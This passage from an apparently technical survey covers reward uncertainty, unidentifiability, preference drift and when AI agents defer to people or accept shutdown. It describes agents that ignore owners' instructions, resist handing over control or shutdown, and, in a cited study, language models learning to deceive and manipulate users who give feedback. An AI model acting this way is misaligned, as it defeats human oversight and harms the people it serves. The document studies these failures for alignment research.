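These are upper limits, and a real agent might need to ask far less. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data would help. The algorithm also assumes that the agent can measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. The vacuuming robot with both features measures a distance of 1 between a room with a sleeper and an ordinary room, but the robot without the second feature measures a distance of 0 and so doesn't ask.

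### A coin the agent doesn't notice

An agent trained on CoinRun, a simple video game, shows this problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. In the test levels the coin is somewhere else, and the agent often goes past it and keeps moving right.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask an expert for its next move. When any of five rules based on how unsure the agent was about what to do decided when it asked, it got the coin more often than without help. But it mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when the coin first appeared in an unusual place. A detector of unusual images did somewhat better when it worked from the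 agent's internal features. Asking at random moments did about as well as that detector and clearly better than the five rules.

To find out why, the researchers trained helpers on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask. A helper given the raw image had the agent ask on 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. A helper given only the agent's internal features had it ask on 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% without it. This second helper had learned to have the agent ask near ledges, where coins often were. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably don't represent the coin at all. Going right was enough during training, so the agent didn't need to detect the coin.

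A broader set of tests gave similar results. In *YRC-Bench* (2025), agents choose when to hand control to a simulated expert. Simple strategies, such as handing over at random, often matched or beat more complex ones. Learned strategies did better with the raw observations than with only the agent's internal features. In *When to ASK* (2026), agents consult a language model in unfamiliar states. This makes frequent questions more practical, but the model's answers may not reflect what the particular user wants.

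Random questions help because they don't depend on the agent noticing anything, but they are wasteful and miss most of the cases that matter. If the vacuuming robot without the second feature asked about one room in ten, chosen at random, it would still start vacuuming in nine out of ten rooms where someone was asleep.

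## Rewards that no amount of data can tell apart

The vacuuming robot could settle its doubt about sleepers with a few ratings of the right kind, but some doubts would remain after any number of ratings. Two rewards are unidentifiable if they predict the same data. Bayes' rule then multiplies their probabilities by the same number with each new piece of data, so their relative odds never change. An agent in that position stays uncertain however long it works for someone. Whether this gives it a permanent reason to ask questions and accept being stopped depends on how the rewards differ.

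### Different rewards, same behaviour

Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, never changes the best policy in a task that goes on forever. For example, Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that four rooms worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as four rooms worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Adding a constant can change the best policy if the agent can end the task. If shutting down is worth 0 and each further step is worth −0.5, the agent should stop, but adding 1 to every step makes each one worth 0.5, so the agent should continue.

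Potential shaping is a less obvious change. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and define a new reward

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where a is the action, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The agent collects potential on entering a state and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole run everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that shaping preserves the best policy in every environment. Apart from positive rescaling, no other change is safe in all of them.

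Suppose a robot watches a gardener water a bed of tomato seedlings. Watering uses up 6 worth of water and effort, a watered bed yields tomatoes one step later, and γ is 0.9. Perhaps the gardener wants the tomatoes, which are worth 10. Giving a watered bed a potential of 10 turns this into a reward that pays 9 for watering, nothing for the harvest, and −10 if a watered bed yields nothing. Or perhaps the gardener just likes the look of a freshly watered bed, which is worth 9. After subtracting the 6, watering is worth:

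| Reward | Ordinary evening | Less patient gardener (γ = 0.5) | Frost about to kill the seedlings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 3 | −1 | −6 |
| Tomatoes, reshaped | 3 | 3 | −6 |
| Look of the bed | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No number of ordinary evenings would be enough to tell these three rewards apart. A frosty evening would show whether the gardener cares about the look of the bed, but the reshaped reward would still lead to the same behavior as the original. Only observing a gardener with the same tastes but less patience, meaning a lower discount factor, could distinguish those two. Shaping is therefore harmless as long as the discount factor stays the same.

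Amin and Singh give a similar example, in which a person in a maze always takes the shortest route to square x. The person may care only about x, or may also like square y, which lies on one of the shortest routes. An observer can find out which by moving the walls. Another layout shows how much the person likes y, because they settle for y when it is at most four steps away and x is at least 11.

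In 2000, Ng and Russell worked out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* exactly which rewards fit a given policy in a fixed environment. If the reward R depends only on the state, a policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The matrices P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy π and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under π. The condition means that taking action a for one step instead of following π never leads to a more valuable state on average. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it, because every policy is then optimal.

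### What extra data can settle

Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can design environments freely needs only about 20 of them to measure how much a person values each of 100 states, to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. The experimenter first has the person choose between pairs of states, which halves the list of candidates for the best state each round, and finds the worst state in the same way. For every other state, the person chooses between getting that state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the person is nearly indifferent, which gives the state's value. One environment can contain many of these choices, so the experimenter needs few environments.

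The method assumes that the person never makes mistakes, and it requires a degree of control over the person's surroundings that Amin and Singh consider unrealistic. Observing the person in only one environment reveals much less about the reward. In Amin and Singh's simulated mazes, where rewards ranged from 0 to 10, even the best estimate from one layout was typically off by more than 5 for at least one square.

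Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a noisily rational person who plans ahead. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk values. The person's choice probabilities supply only n(k − 1) independent facts, because in each state they add up to one. So n numbers remain free. In a house with 10 rooms and four possible moves in each, that leaves 10 free numbers out of 40. Every reward that fits has the form

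R(s, a) = β ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where π(a|s) is the probability that the person chooses a in state s, and v can be any function that gives each state a value. The difficulty is the same as with the tomatoes, because behaviour mixes the reward for a step with the value of where it leads.

Cao and colleagues prove that watching two people with the same reward can remove this ambiguity, apart from a constant. The two people's discount factors or environments must differ enough that no adjustment to v other than a constant could explain the behaviour of both. The observer must also know how noisy each person's choices are and how much each discounts the future.

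In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what many kinds of data can't determine about a reward, even in unlimited amounts. One of their results is that people's mistakes can reveal how strongly they prefer one option to another. Suppose someone with β = 1 picks tea over coffee 73% of the time and coffee over water 95% of the time. Tea must be worth about 1 more to them than coffee, and coffee about 3 more than water, so a coffee is worth more to them than a coin toss between tea and water. Someone who never erred would reveal only the order of the three drinks, which isn't enough to tell whether the coffee or the coin toss is worth more to them.

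If an agent works in the environment where it learned, most of the remaining ambiguity makes no difference to its best policy. The ambiguity can matter when the environment changes. Suppose a plant food turns flowers red or white with equal probability, and using it is worth 1 on average. The gardener may value both colours at 1, or red at 11 and white at −9. If the next batch produces white flowers 80% of the time, using it is worth 1 in the first case and −5 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the odds of an action's outcomes change, a reward that perfectly explained the old behaviour could give that action any average value.

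That result holds only if the reward depends on an action's outcome and not just on the action. Asking the gardener to compare a red flower with a white one would remove the ambiguity. In general, combining two kinds of data helps if each resolves an ambiguity that the other doesn't, but Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds leave similar ambiguities unless the data come from several environments.

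### Comparisons of language-model answers

Developers usually fit reward models for language models with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers answer y to answer y′ depends only on the difference between their scores, r(x, y) − r(x, y′), where x is the prompt. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores leaves every predicted preference unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts, so the zero point for each prompt is arbitrary.

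The zero point matters for deference because the off-switch game compares an action with doing nothing, which is worth 0. Comparing two answers about a drug dose can show which is better, but not whether either is better than asking a question or saying nothing, unless people compare the answers with those options too. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that if a model also has to learn how much judgements of each answer vary, comparisons don't determine the overall scale either. Extra labels that record whether single answers pass two quality thresholds determine both the scale and the zero point.

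Comparisons also have to link the answers to one another. If people compare A only with B and C only with D, no amount of data will show whether A is better than C. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that for a fixed set of items, the standard guarantee requires a strongly connected graph of comparisons, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. A neural network can compare unlinked answers by using features they share, but its scores there are extrapolations.

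In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) measure how strongly a dataset's comparisons link to the answers that a reward model will later judge. They trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them on general instructions from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Two safety datasets had the weakest links to the test answers and gave accuracies of 74% and 75%. A third dataset, SHP, had the strongest links and gave 78%. UltraFeedback itself gave 82%, partly because the model trained on it learned larger differences between scores. The test labels came from another reward model, so these accuracies measure agreement with that model, not directly with people. Weak links are a milder problem than missing ones because more comparisons can make up for them.

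Pooling different people's answers creates an ambiguity that more comparisons can't remove. Suppose half of users prefer short answers to medium ones and medium ones to long ones, and the other half prefer the reverse. Each length then wins half of its comparisons. The same would happen if everyone chose by tossing a coin, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people do sometimes label answers without having any preference between them. Asking people to rank all three lengths would separate the two cases, because in the divided population nobody would put medium first. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general proof that identifying a mixture of types of people requires rankings of at least three answers.

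### When people's errors are unknown too

All of these identification results assume that the observer knows how people turn what they want into what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy p(R). Even an observer who can predict everything the person will ever do has many pairs to choose from:

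| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| R, a sensible reward | With ordinary human biases |
| Nothing | By a fixed rule that ignores rewards |
| To do exactly what they do at each step | By taking the best immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly what they do at each step | By taking the worst immediate reward |
| −R, the reverse of the sensible reward | As if their reward were the reverse of what it is |

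Any reward fits any policy, because some planner turns that reward into that policy. So whatever an agent does, there is a possible reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward.

Preferring simple explanations usually helps with such problems but does little here, even though a person who acts against their own wishes at every step hardly sounds like a simple explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying a planner to its reward takes very little code, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. The middle three pairs in the table can be built from the policy with a few extra instructions, so they are nearly as simple as any pair that fits could be. The last pair needs only two more minus signs than the first, so simplicity can hardly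 distinguish a reward from its exact opposite.

These proofs assume a programming language in which such operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Their evidence is that a sensible pair has to include many details about human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational.

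Yet people routinely judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that, given a small set of them, the rest could be learned from data. The noisily rational model is a crude example. If a designer allows for every kind of error, data can't narrow the posterior, but allowing for only a few kinds risks the confident mistakes that misspecification causes.

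Less extreme assumptions about people also change what an agent learns. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) fits rewards to the same human preferences between clips of behaviour under two models, one in which people judge a clip by its total reward and one in which they judge it by how far it falls short of the best decisions. The two models produce different rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how far a person can depart from several standard models before the inferred reward becomes faulty.

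An agent that thought the reversed pair was as likely as the original would have no reason to defer to human oversight, even though it would be as uncertain as possible about which of the two was right. It would give R and −R equal probability, so every action would have an average value of zero. An owner's order to stop would mean "stop" under one pair and "carry on" under the other, so it wouldn't help the agent choose between them.

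### Why permanent uncertainty gets averaged away

These ambiguities differ in whether they affect what the agent should do:

| What the data leave open | What would settle it | Effect on the best action |
|---|---|---|
| A constant added to every step | Comparisons with doing nothing | Only if the agent can end the task |
| Potential shaping | People with other discount factors | None at the same discount factor |
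| Rewards that agree on every choice so far | New environments | Can change it in new situations |
| How value is split between outcomes | Direct comparisons of the outcomes | Can change it when the odds change |
| The zero point for each prompt | Quality thresholds, or comparisons with no answer | Can change it when silence is an option |
| The reward and the errors together | Assumptions about how people err | Can reverse it anywhere |

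Rewards that differ only by shaping all recommend the same action, so an agent left with infinitely many of them has no reason for caution. A wide posterior is therefore a poor sign of deference. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) estimates a posterior over the rewards that a language model might be pursuing, and uses the posterior's variance to measure how ambiguous the reward is. That variance includes differences that would never affect a decision. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) instead measures how much loss the ambiguity could cause in a particular use, by finding the choice whose worst loss across the remaining rewards is smallest. If the gardener may want either tomatoes or a freshly watered bed, this loss is 0 on an ordinary evening. On a frosty evening it is 3 for a robot that must either water or not, because leaving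 the bed dry loses 3 if the gardener wants it freshly watered, and watering loses 6 if they want tomatoes.

When the remaining rewards do disagree about actions, an agent that can't learn any more acts on their average, as the robot with the box of papers did. Yudkowsky argues that permanent uncertainty therefore produces no more deference than a fixed goal would. If reward Rᵢ has probability pᵢ and policy π earns Vᵢ(π) under it, the policy's expected value is

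p₁V₁(π) + p₂V₂(π) + … = V̄(π),

where V̄ is the value under the average reward, p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + …. The two sides are equal because the value of a policy is a weighted sum of rewards, and if nothing the agent can observe depends on which reward is true, the weights are the same for all of them.

Suppose two rewards are equally likely, and a safe act is worth 1 under both. A risky act is worth +10 under one reward and −12 under the other, so it averages −1 and the agent chooses the safe act. If the bad result is −6 instead, the risky act averages 2 and the agent takes it, despite a 50% chance of doing harm. The agent's choice switches when the bad result is −8. Asking doesn't help in either case, because each answer is as likely under one reward as under the other, so the odds stay at 50%. If someone could reliably tell the agent which reward is correct, asking first would average 5.5 in both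 cases, and the agent would wait for the answer.

With −12, the agent's restraint is permanent, but it isn't deference. An owner who knew the risky act was worth +10 couldn't persuade the agent to take it, because the agent would treat the owner's instructions as uninformative.

A designer might look for a middle way, in which people serve the true reward well but their behaviour doesn't reveal what it is. Yudkowsky points out that an AI could probably find something that does even better on every reward it still considers possible. Suppose the garden owner from the earlier example wants either a meadow or a lawn and always plants a mixture worth 6 in both cases. The robot can't learn which one the owner wants by watching, and letting the owner take over is better than a guess worth 5. But if the robot can plant the same mixture more skilfully, for a value of 8, it has no reason to hand over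 the job.

### What lasting deference requires

Ambiguity about the reward produces deference when the possible rewards favor different actions. Suppose a robot has taken over the watering and thinks the reward is equally likely to depend on the tomatoes or on the look of the bed. On ordinary evenings, watering is worth 3 under both rewards, so Δ is zero and the robot waters without asking. When frost is about to kill the seedlings, watering is worth −6 under one reward and 3 under the other, an average of −1.5, while leaving the bed dry is worth 0. Asking a gardener who answers reliably raises the expected value to 1.5. Δ therefore rises from 0 to 1.5, although the robot's posterior hasn't changed since the day before.

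The agent keeps deferring only if the remaining rewards disagree about the actions available to it and the human can still resolve the disagreement when it arises. If the gardener is away on the frosty evening, the robot acts on the average of the remaining rewards and leaves the bed dry. It does the same if the gardener has no preference to report, or if it can't interpret the gardener's answer because it doesn't know what kind of errors to expect.

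The gardener's answer does separate the two rewards, so this isn't unidentifiability in the strictest sense. But a changing world can keep producing unfamiliar situations for a long time, and in these, evidence that once seemed complete turns out to have left something open. A robot whose hypotheses include the relevant difference will then ask, even after years of agreement. It must also expect the answer to come from the human, because an agent that could find out some other way would have the reason to resist shutdown that fully updated deference describes.

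Each answer also resolves the disagreement that prompted the question. Once the gardener has said what to do in a frost, Δ is zero in every later frost. If the robot's remaining hypotheses disagree only about frost, drought and holidays, three reliable answers will end its deference in the garden.

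## Preferences that change over time

In the garden example, three reliable answers end the robot's deference only if the gardener's preferences stay the same. An agent that expects preferences to change over time never becomes certain of them, because they may have changed since it gathered its evidence.

### Why the variance stops falling

Suppose a household robot cooks for its owner. Let θ be how much the owner values a spicy dinner this week, where a mild one is worth 0. Each week θ changes by a random step with mean 0 and variance q, and the robot gets one noisy reading of θ, such as how much food the owner leaves on the plate, with noise variance r.

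Let M be the variance of the robot's posterior just before a reading. The reading reduces it to Mr/(M + r), and the next step of drift adds q. The variance stops changing when the two effects balance:

M = Mr/(M + r) + q.

Multiplying out gives M² − qM − qr = 0, so

M = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2,

and the variance just after a reading is M − q.

With q = 0.01 and r = 1, M is about 0.105 and the variance after each reading settles to a floor near 0.095. If the owner's taste were fixed, the same readings would shrink the variance to zero. When drift is slow, this floor is roughly √(qr), so reducing the drift variance q by a factor of 100 lowers the floor by only a factor of ten.

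Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025), in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, describe the weights behind this floor. Here each new reading gets a weight of 9.5% and the previous estimate keeps the other 90.5%, so a reading loses half its influence in about seven weeks. After ten years of cooking, the robot knows only as much as it would have learned from ten or eleven readings of a fixed taste.

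### When the robot still asks

As long as the robot keeps getting readings, the uncertainty left by drift preserves its caution only when its estimate of θ is near zero. If the owner is rational, the deference incentive Δ is about 0.08 when the estimate is 0.1, but about 0.00005 when it is 1. If asking a question reduces the reward by 0.01, the robot asks only when its estimate is within about 0.45 of zero. With a noisily rational owner (β = 1), it defers only within about 0.05 of zero, even if asking doesn't reduce the reward.

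If the readings stop, the variance grows by 0.01 a week. A robot that could learn only by asking, and whose estimate was 1, would stop asking and start again about 25 weeks later if it counted only the benefit to that week's dinner. A robot that assumed that taste was fixed would never start again.

Sudden changes are harder to handle. Suppose the owner develops a stomach ulcer and θ drops overnight from 1 to −1. On average, the robot needs four more readings before it starts asking, and seven before its estimate falls to zero. It still adapts far faster than a robot that had taken 100 readings of a taste it assumed was fixed, which would need another 100 to bring its estimate down to zero.

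### Choosing the drift rate

All of this depends on q, which somebody has to choose or estimate. If the true value is 0.01, three different assumptions work out as follows:

| Assumed q | Share of last week's estimate kept | Variance the robot believes | Actual mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.62 | 0.45 |

If the drift rate is set too low, the robot becomes falsely certain again. When the first robot's estimate is 0.5, it puts the chance that the owner would rather have a mild dinner below one in a million, while the true chance is about 24%. Asking would be worth about 0.10, but the robot calculates a value of almost nothing. More readings don't help, because the robot keeps giving too much weight to the old ones.

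If the assumed rate of drift is too high, the robot discards what people have taught it. After five weeks a reading has lost 99% of its influence, so an owner who can't stand coriander has to keep saying so. But the robot at least represents its own uncertainty and errs on the side of asking, so a designer might be tempted to assume more drift than they believe in.

No single rate of discounting old evidence suits every kind of preference. *WASP* (2026) compared how well different parts of a user's history predicted that user's writing, and the most recent part did best for both product reviews and abstracts. The oldest part improved on a baseline of another person's text about half as much as the newest part did for reviews, but only about 7% as much for abstracts.

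People also differ in how consistently they choose. In *DRACULA* (2026), users chose what they wanted a research assistant to do, then chose again later. Their consistency ranged from 0.43 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the changes came from context rather than drift. One user wanted definitions in a report meant for an audience, but not in a report to read alone. A robot whose reward model had no feature for the audience would treat this as a change of mind, and might forget an answer that was still correct for the next report.

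### Learning from comparisons that go out of date

Developers usually train language models on comparisons as if all of them were equally current. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model to people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Their non-stationary version, NS-DPO, multiplies each comparison's contribution to the training loss by

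γ^(T − t − 1),

where t is the time of the comparison and T is the present. (Here γ discounts old data, not future reward.) At γ = 0.95, a comparison from 51 steps ago counts for about 8% as much as one from the last step.

The theory behind NS-DPO assumes only that the total change in the reward parameters stays within a known budget B, so the drift need not follow a random walk. For a simple class of models with d features, Son and colleagues set γ to 1 − √(B/(dT)), which discounts old data faster when B is larger. Their upper bound on the lost reward then shrinks with the amount of data n as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for standard methods that assume fixed preferences. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data, rather than four times as much.

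Experiments with non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO) used Llama-2-7B and comparisons spread over 100 time steps, and simulated drift by switching partway from one reward model's judgements to another's. When the switch came late and reversed most of the judgements, NS-DPO predicted the current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary DPO. It did as well as DPO when preferences stayed the same. Adding the date to each prompt, so that ordinary DPO could in principle learn the trend, made little difference.

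NS-DPO fits one model to recent preferences and has no posterior that widens as the data age, so it gives an assistant no reason to ask the user questions while preferences are changing. Most methods for personal assistants have the same limitation. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) combines a sliding window with an exponential average to follow both fast and slow changes. *SPRInG* (2026) updates the assistant only on interactions that seem to show drift, and identifies separating drift from passing noise as the central difficulty. This is the same problem as choosing q, but it arises at each interaction.

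### Assistants that keep to the old preference

Real preferences seem to change more in sudden jumps than by gradual drift. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape et al., 2026) reports a 13-week study in which 160 people planned new experiences and listed six preferences that each experience might affect. They rated those preferences before the experience and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the experiences, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that change may come from inconsistency in how people fill in ratings.

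Li and colleagues then wrote six-month chat histories for simulated users, in which a life event changes a preference but the user mentions only the event. For example, a user who liked Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice. All 25 models in the main test picked the outdated preference more often than if their errors had been spread evenly, but only slightly on average (29% of wrong answers against 25%). The models also did badly on preferences that hadn't changed.

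A smaller test separates memory from inference more clearly. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the relevant conversations for 200 questions about changed preferences, and the models answered 27% and 58% correctly. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. The models could use the new preference once they knew it, but they often failed to infer it from the event that caused the change. People given the old preference and the conversation about the event picked the intended new preference for 87% of the questions sampled.

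Discounting old messages can't solve this, because the event may be the only evidence of the change. An agent with an explicit drift model could instead raise q when its owner mentions a new job or a diagnosis, which would widen its posterior when a question was most useful.

The wider posterior would still have to affect what the assistant does. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in conversations where a preference was established, had become uncertain, or had been replaced. Most people in their study wanted the assistant to act on an established preference, and to ask, check or hedge on an uncertain one. The models responded acceptably 83% of the time when the preference was established, 37% when it was uncertain and 48% when it had been replaced. Yet when the models had to pick a suitable reply from a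 list, they were right more than 80% of the time in all three cases.

In four of the models, Dey and colleagues could tell from the internal activations which of the three cases applied, with 80% accuracy. Strengthening or removing that signal hardly changed the replies. Prompting didn't fix the problem either, because it tended to make the models more cautious everywhere, including where the preference was settled. Training that rewarded a link between the state of the preference and the model's choice of response worked better. It raised the average share of acceptable responses to 65.5%, compared with 55.5% under ordinary reinforcement learning.

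### An agent that can change what people want

An assistant that models changing preferences may also learn which of its own actions change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this situation with a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has a set of world states S, a set of actions A, and a set Θ of cognitive states, which include a person's preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ. The rule for what happens next is

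T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

the probability of the next world state s′ and the next cognitive state θ′, given the current ones and the agent's action a. The agent can therefore change the person as well as the world, and the same event can get a different score before and after the change. If no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

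In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates exposure at −100, but the first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at +100. If leaving him alone is worth 0 and the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, exposing him scores higher over three or more steps. An off switch protects Bob only if the system consults him before the first exposure, because afterwards he approves of being exposed.

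The cooking robot has a similar incentive if it aims to satisfy the owner at each dinner. When its estimate is 0.1, it loses about 0.08 per dinner because it doesn't know the owner's taste. It could avoid that loss by getting the owner into a fixed habit, and do even better by making them crave chilli.

Carroll and colleagues say an objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences evolve differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. For simple cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone, they prove that maximising ratings as they arrive makes influence optimal over a long enough horizon if the average long-run reward after the change is higher than any the system could get without it. Planning over shorter horizons removes some of these incentives but not all. For example, clickbait earns reward immediately,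 and only a system that plans further ahead accounts for the later loss of trust.

They compare eight objectives, and each has a cost:

| Objective | What the agent maximises | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, judged by the person at that step | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | Everything, judged by the person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
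| Initial reward | Everything, judged by the person at the start | It can lock in old preferences, and can still change people |
| Natural shifts | Each step, judged by the preferences they would have had without the agent | It gives up on helping people improve on these, and can still change people |
| Constrained real-time | Real-time reward, with preferences evolving as they would without the agent | It rules out good influence and often leaves only inaction |
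| Myopic | The current step only | The agent is less capable, and clickbait still pays |
| Privileged reward | One reward function chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the agent can still move people away from it |
| ParetoUD | An efficient policy that no reachable reward function rates below inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

An agent that optimizes a person's initial reward can harm them, even though it gains nothing directly from changing their preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek most wants to be a poet but would hate the life. An agent that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

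Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which avoids deciding which version of a person is right. It would leave Bob alone, but it could also prevent a therapy or teaching assistant from doing its job if even one possible version of the user objected. They note that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count, so they don't consider the problem hopeless. Their analysis assumes that the agent already knows every reward function and how each action changes them. The conflict therefore doesn't come from uncertainty, and neither more learning nor more doubt would settle it.

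Language models can learn to exploit such incentives. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B on approval from simulated users. In one setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In a second setting, it learned to encourage destructive habits in users who rewarded encouragement, even when such users were only 2% of the total, while treating everyone else normally. Filtering the training data with another language model helped in some settings but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The first setting is the closest to Carroll and colleagues' model, although Williams and colleagues call it unrealistic. In the second, the model exploited users' existing weaknesses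 more than it changed what they wanted.

Asking people what they want may not protect them, because the question can influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of evidence that people partly construct their preferences when asked about them. For example, more people favour a medical treatment when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Kanwal and Tran want designers to consider how well an AI system satisfies preferences and also to limit how far it may shape them. Without such a limit, an agent that gains from a "yes" could ask permission before every step and still choose the wording most likely to get it.

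## Keeping the uncertainty wide on purpose

A robot that overestimates how fast its owner's tastes drift stays uncertain and keeps asking. A designer could aim for the same effect even when tastes are fixed, by making the robot learn less from its evidence than it could. Or the designer could leave the robot's beliefs alone and change how it acts on them, so that even a small doubt makes it careful.

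### Discounting the evidence

Suppose a robot takes noisy readings of U, the fixed value of some action. Its prior variance is 1 and each reading has noise variance 1, so after n readings its posterior variance is 1/(1 + n). The simplest way to keep the posterior wide is to tell the robot that its readings are noisier than they are. If it believes the noise variance is 10, it counts ten readings as one.

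A discount on the evidence does the same thing. Before applying Bayes' rule, the robot raises the likelihood (the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data) to a power η, often called the learning rate. At η = 1 it updates normally, and at η = 0 it never learns. In this example the variance becomes

1/(1 + ηn),

which goes to zero for any fixed η above zero. A robot with η = 0.1 needs ten times as many readings to become equally certain, but it gets there. Overstating the noise in people's choices may not even slow a robot down. The maximum-likelihood robot of Milli and colleagues usually ranks actions the same way whatever β it assumes.

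A fixed discount doesn't move the robot towards the truth either. Avella Medina, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations*, prove that for a broad class of models with few parameters, the discounted posterior ends up centred on the same estimate as the ordinary one. It is only wider, as though the robot had seen ηn observations instead of n. If the model is wrong, the robot still becomes certain of the same wrong reward, but later. However, they also show that if there is a small chance that the model is wrong, some η below 1 brings the posterior closer, on average, to the one a correct model would give. The best η falls as errors in the model become more likely or larger.

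Data do little to help a designer choose η. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) shows that once the sample is moderately large, η makes almost no difference to a model's predictions, even if the model is wrong. But η can strongly affect deference. Suppose two robots have each had 100 readings and estimate U at 0.3, one with η = 1 and the other with η = 0.1. They predict the next reading almost equally well, but with an owner who never errs, the deference incentive Δ is about 0.00004 for the first and 0.025 for the second.

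One proposed way to choose η compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in a standard linear model with normal noise, this check cannot distinguish between values of η. Other methods reflect different goals, as *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) notes, but none of those goals is to make a robot ask often enough.

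### A cap on the evidence

To stop the variance reaching zero, the discount has to grow with the data. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, assume that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of data that would fit the model. They therefore update on the fact that the two are close, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, and not on the exact observations. The result, the coarsened posterior, is roughly what a robot gets by raising the likelihood to the power 1/(1 + n/α). Its n observations then count as

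n/(1 + n/α),

which never exceeds α. In the example with prior and noise variance 1, the variance stops falling at 1/(1 + α).

| Readings | Ordinary variance | With η = 0.1 | Capped at α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.091 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0099 | 0.092 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.091 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0.091 |

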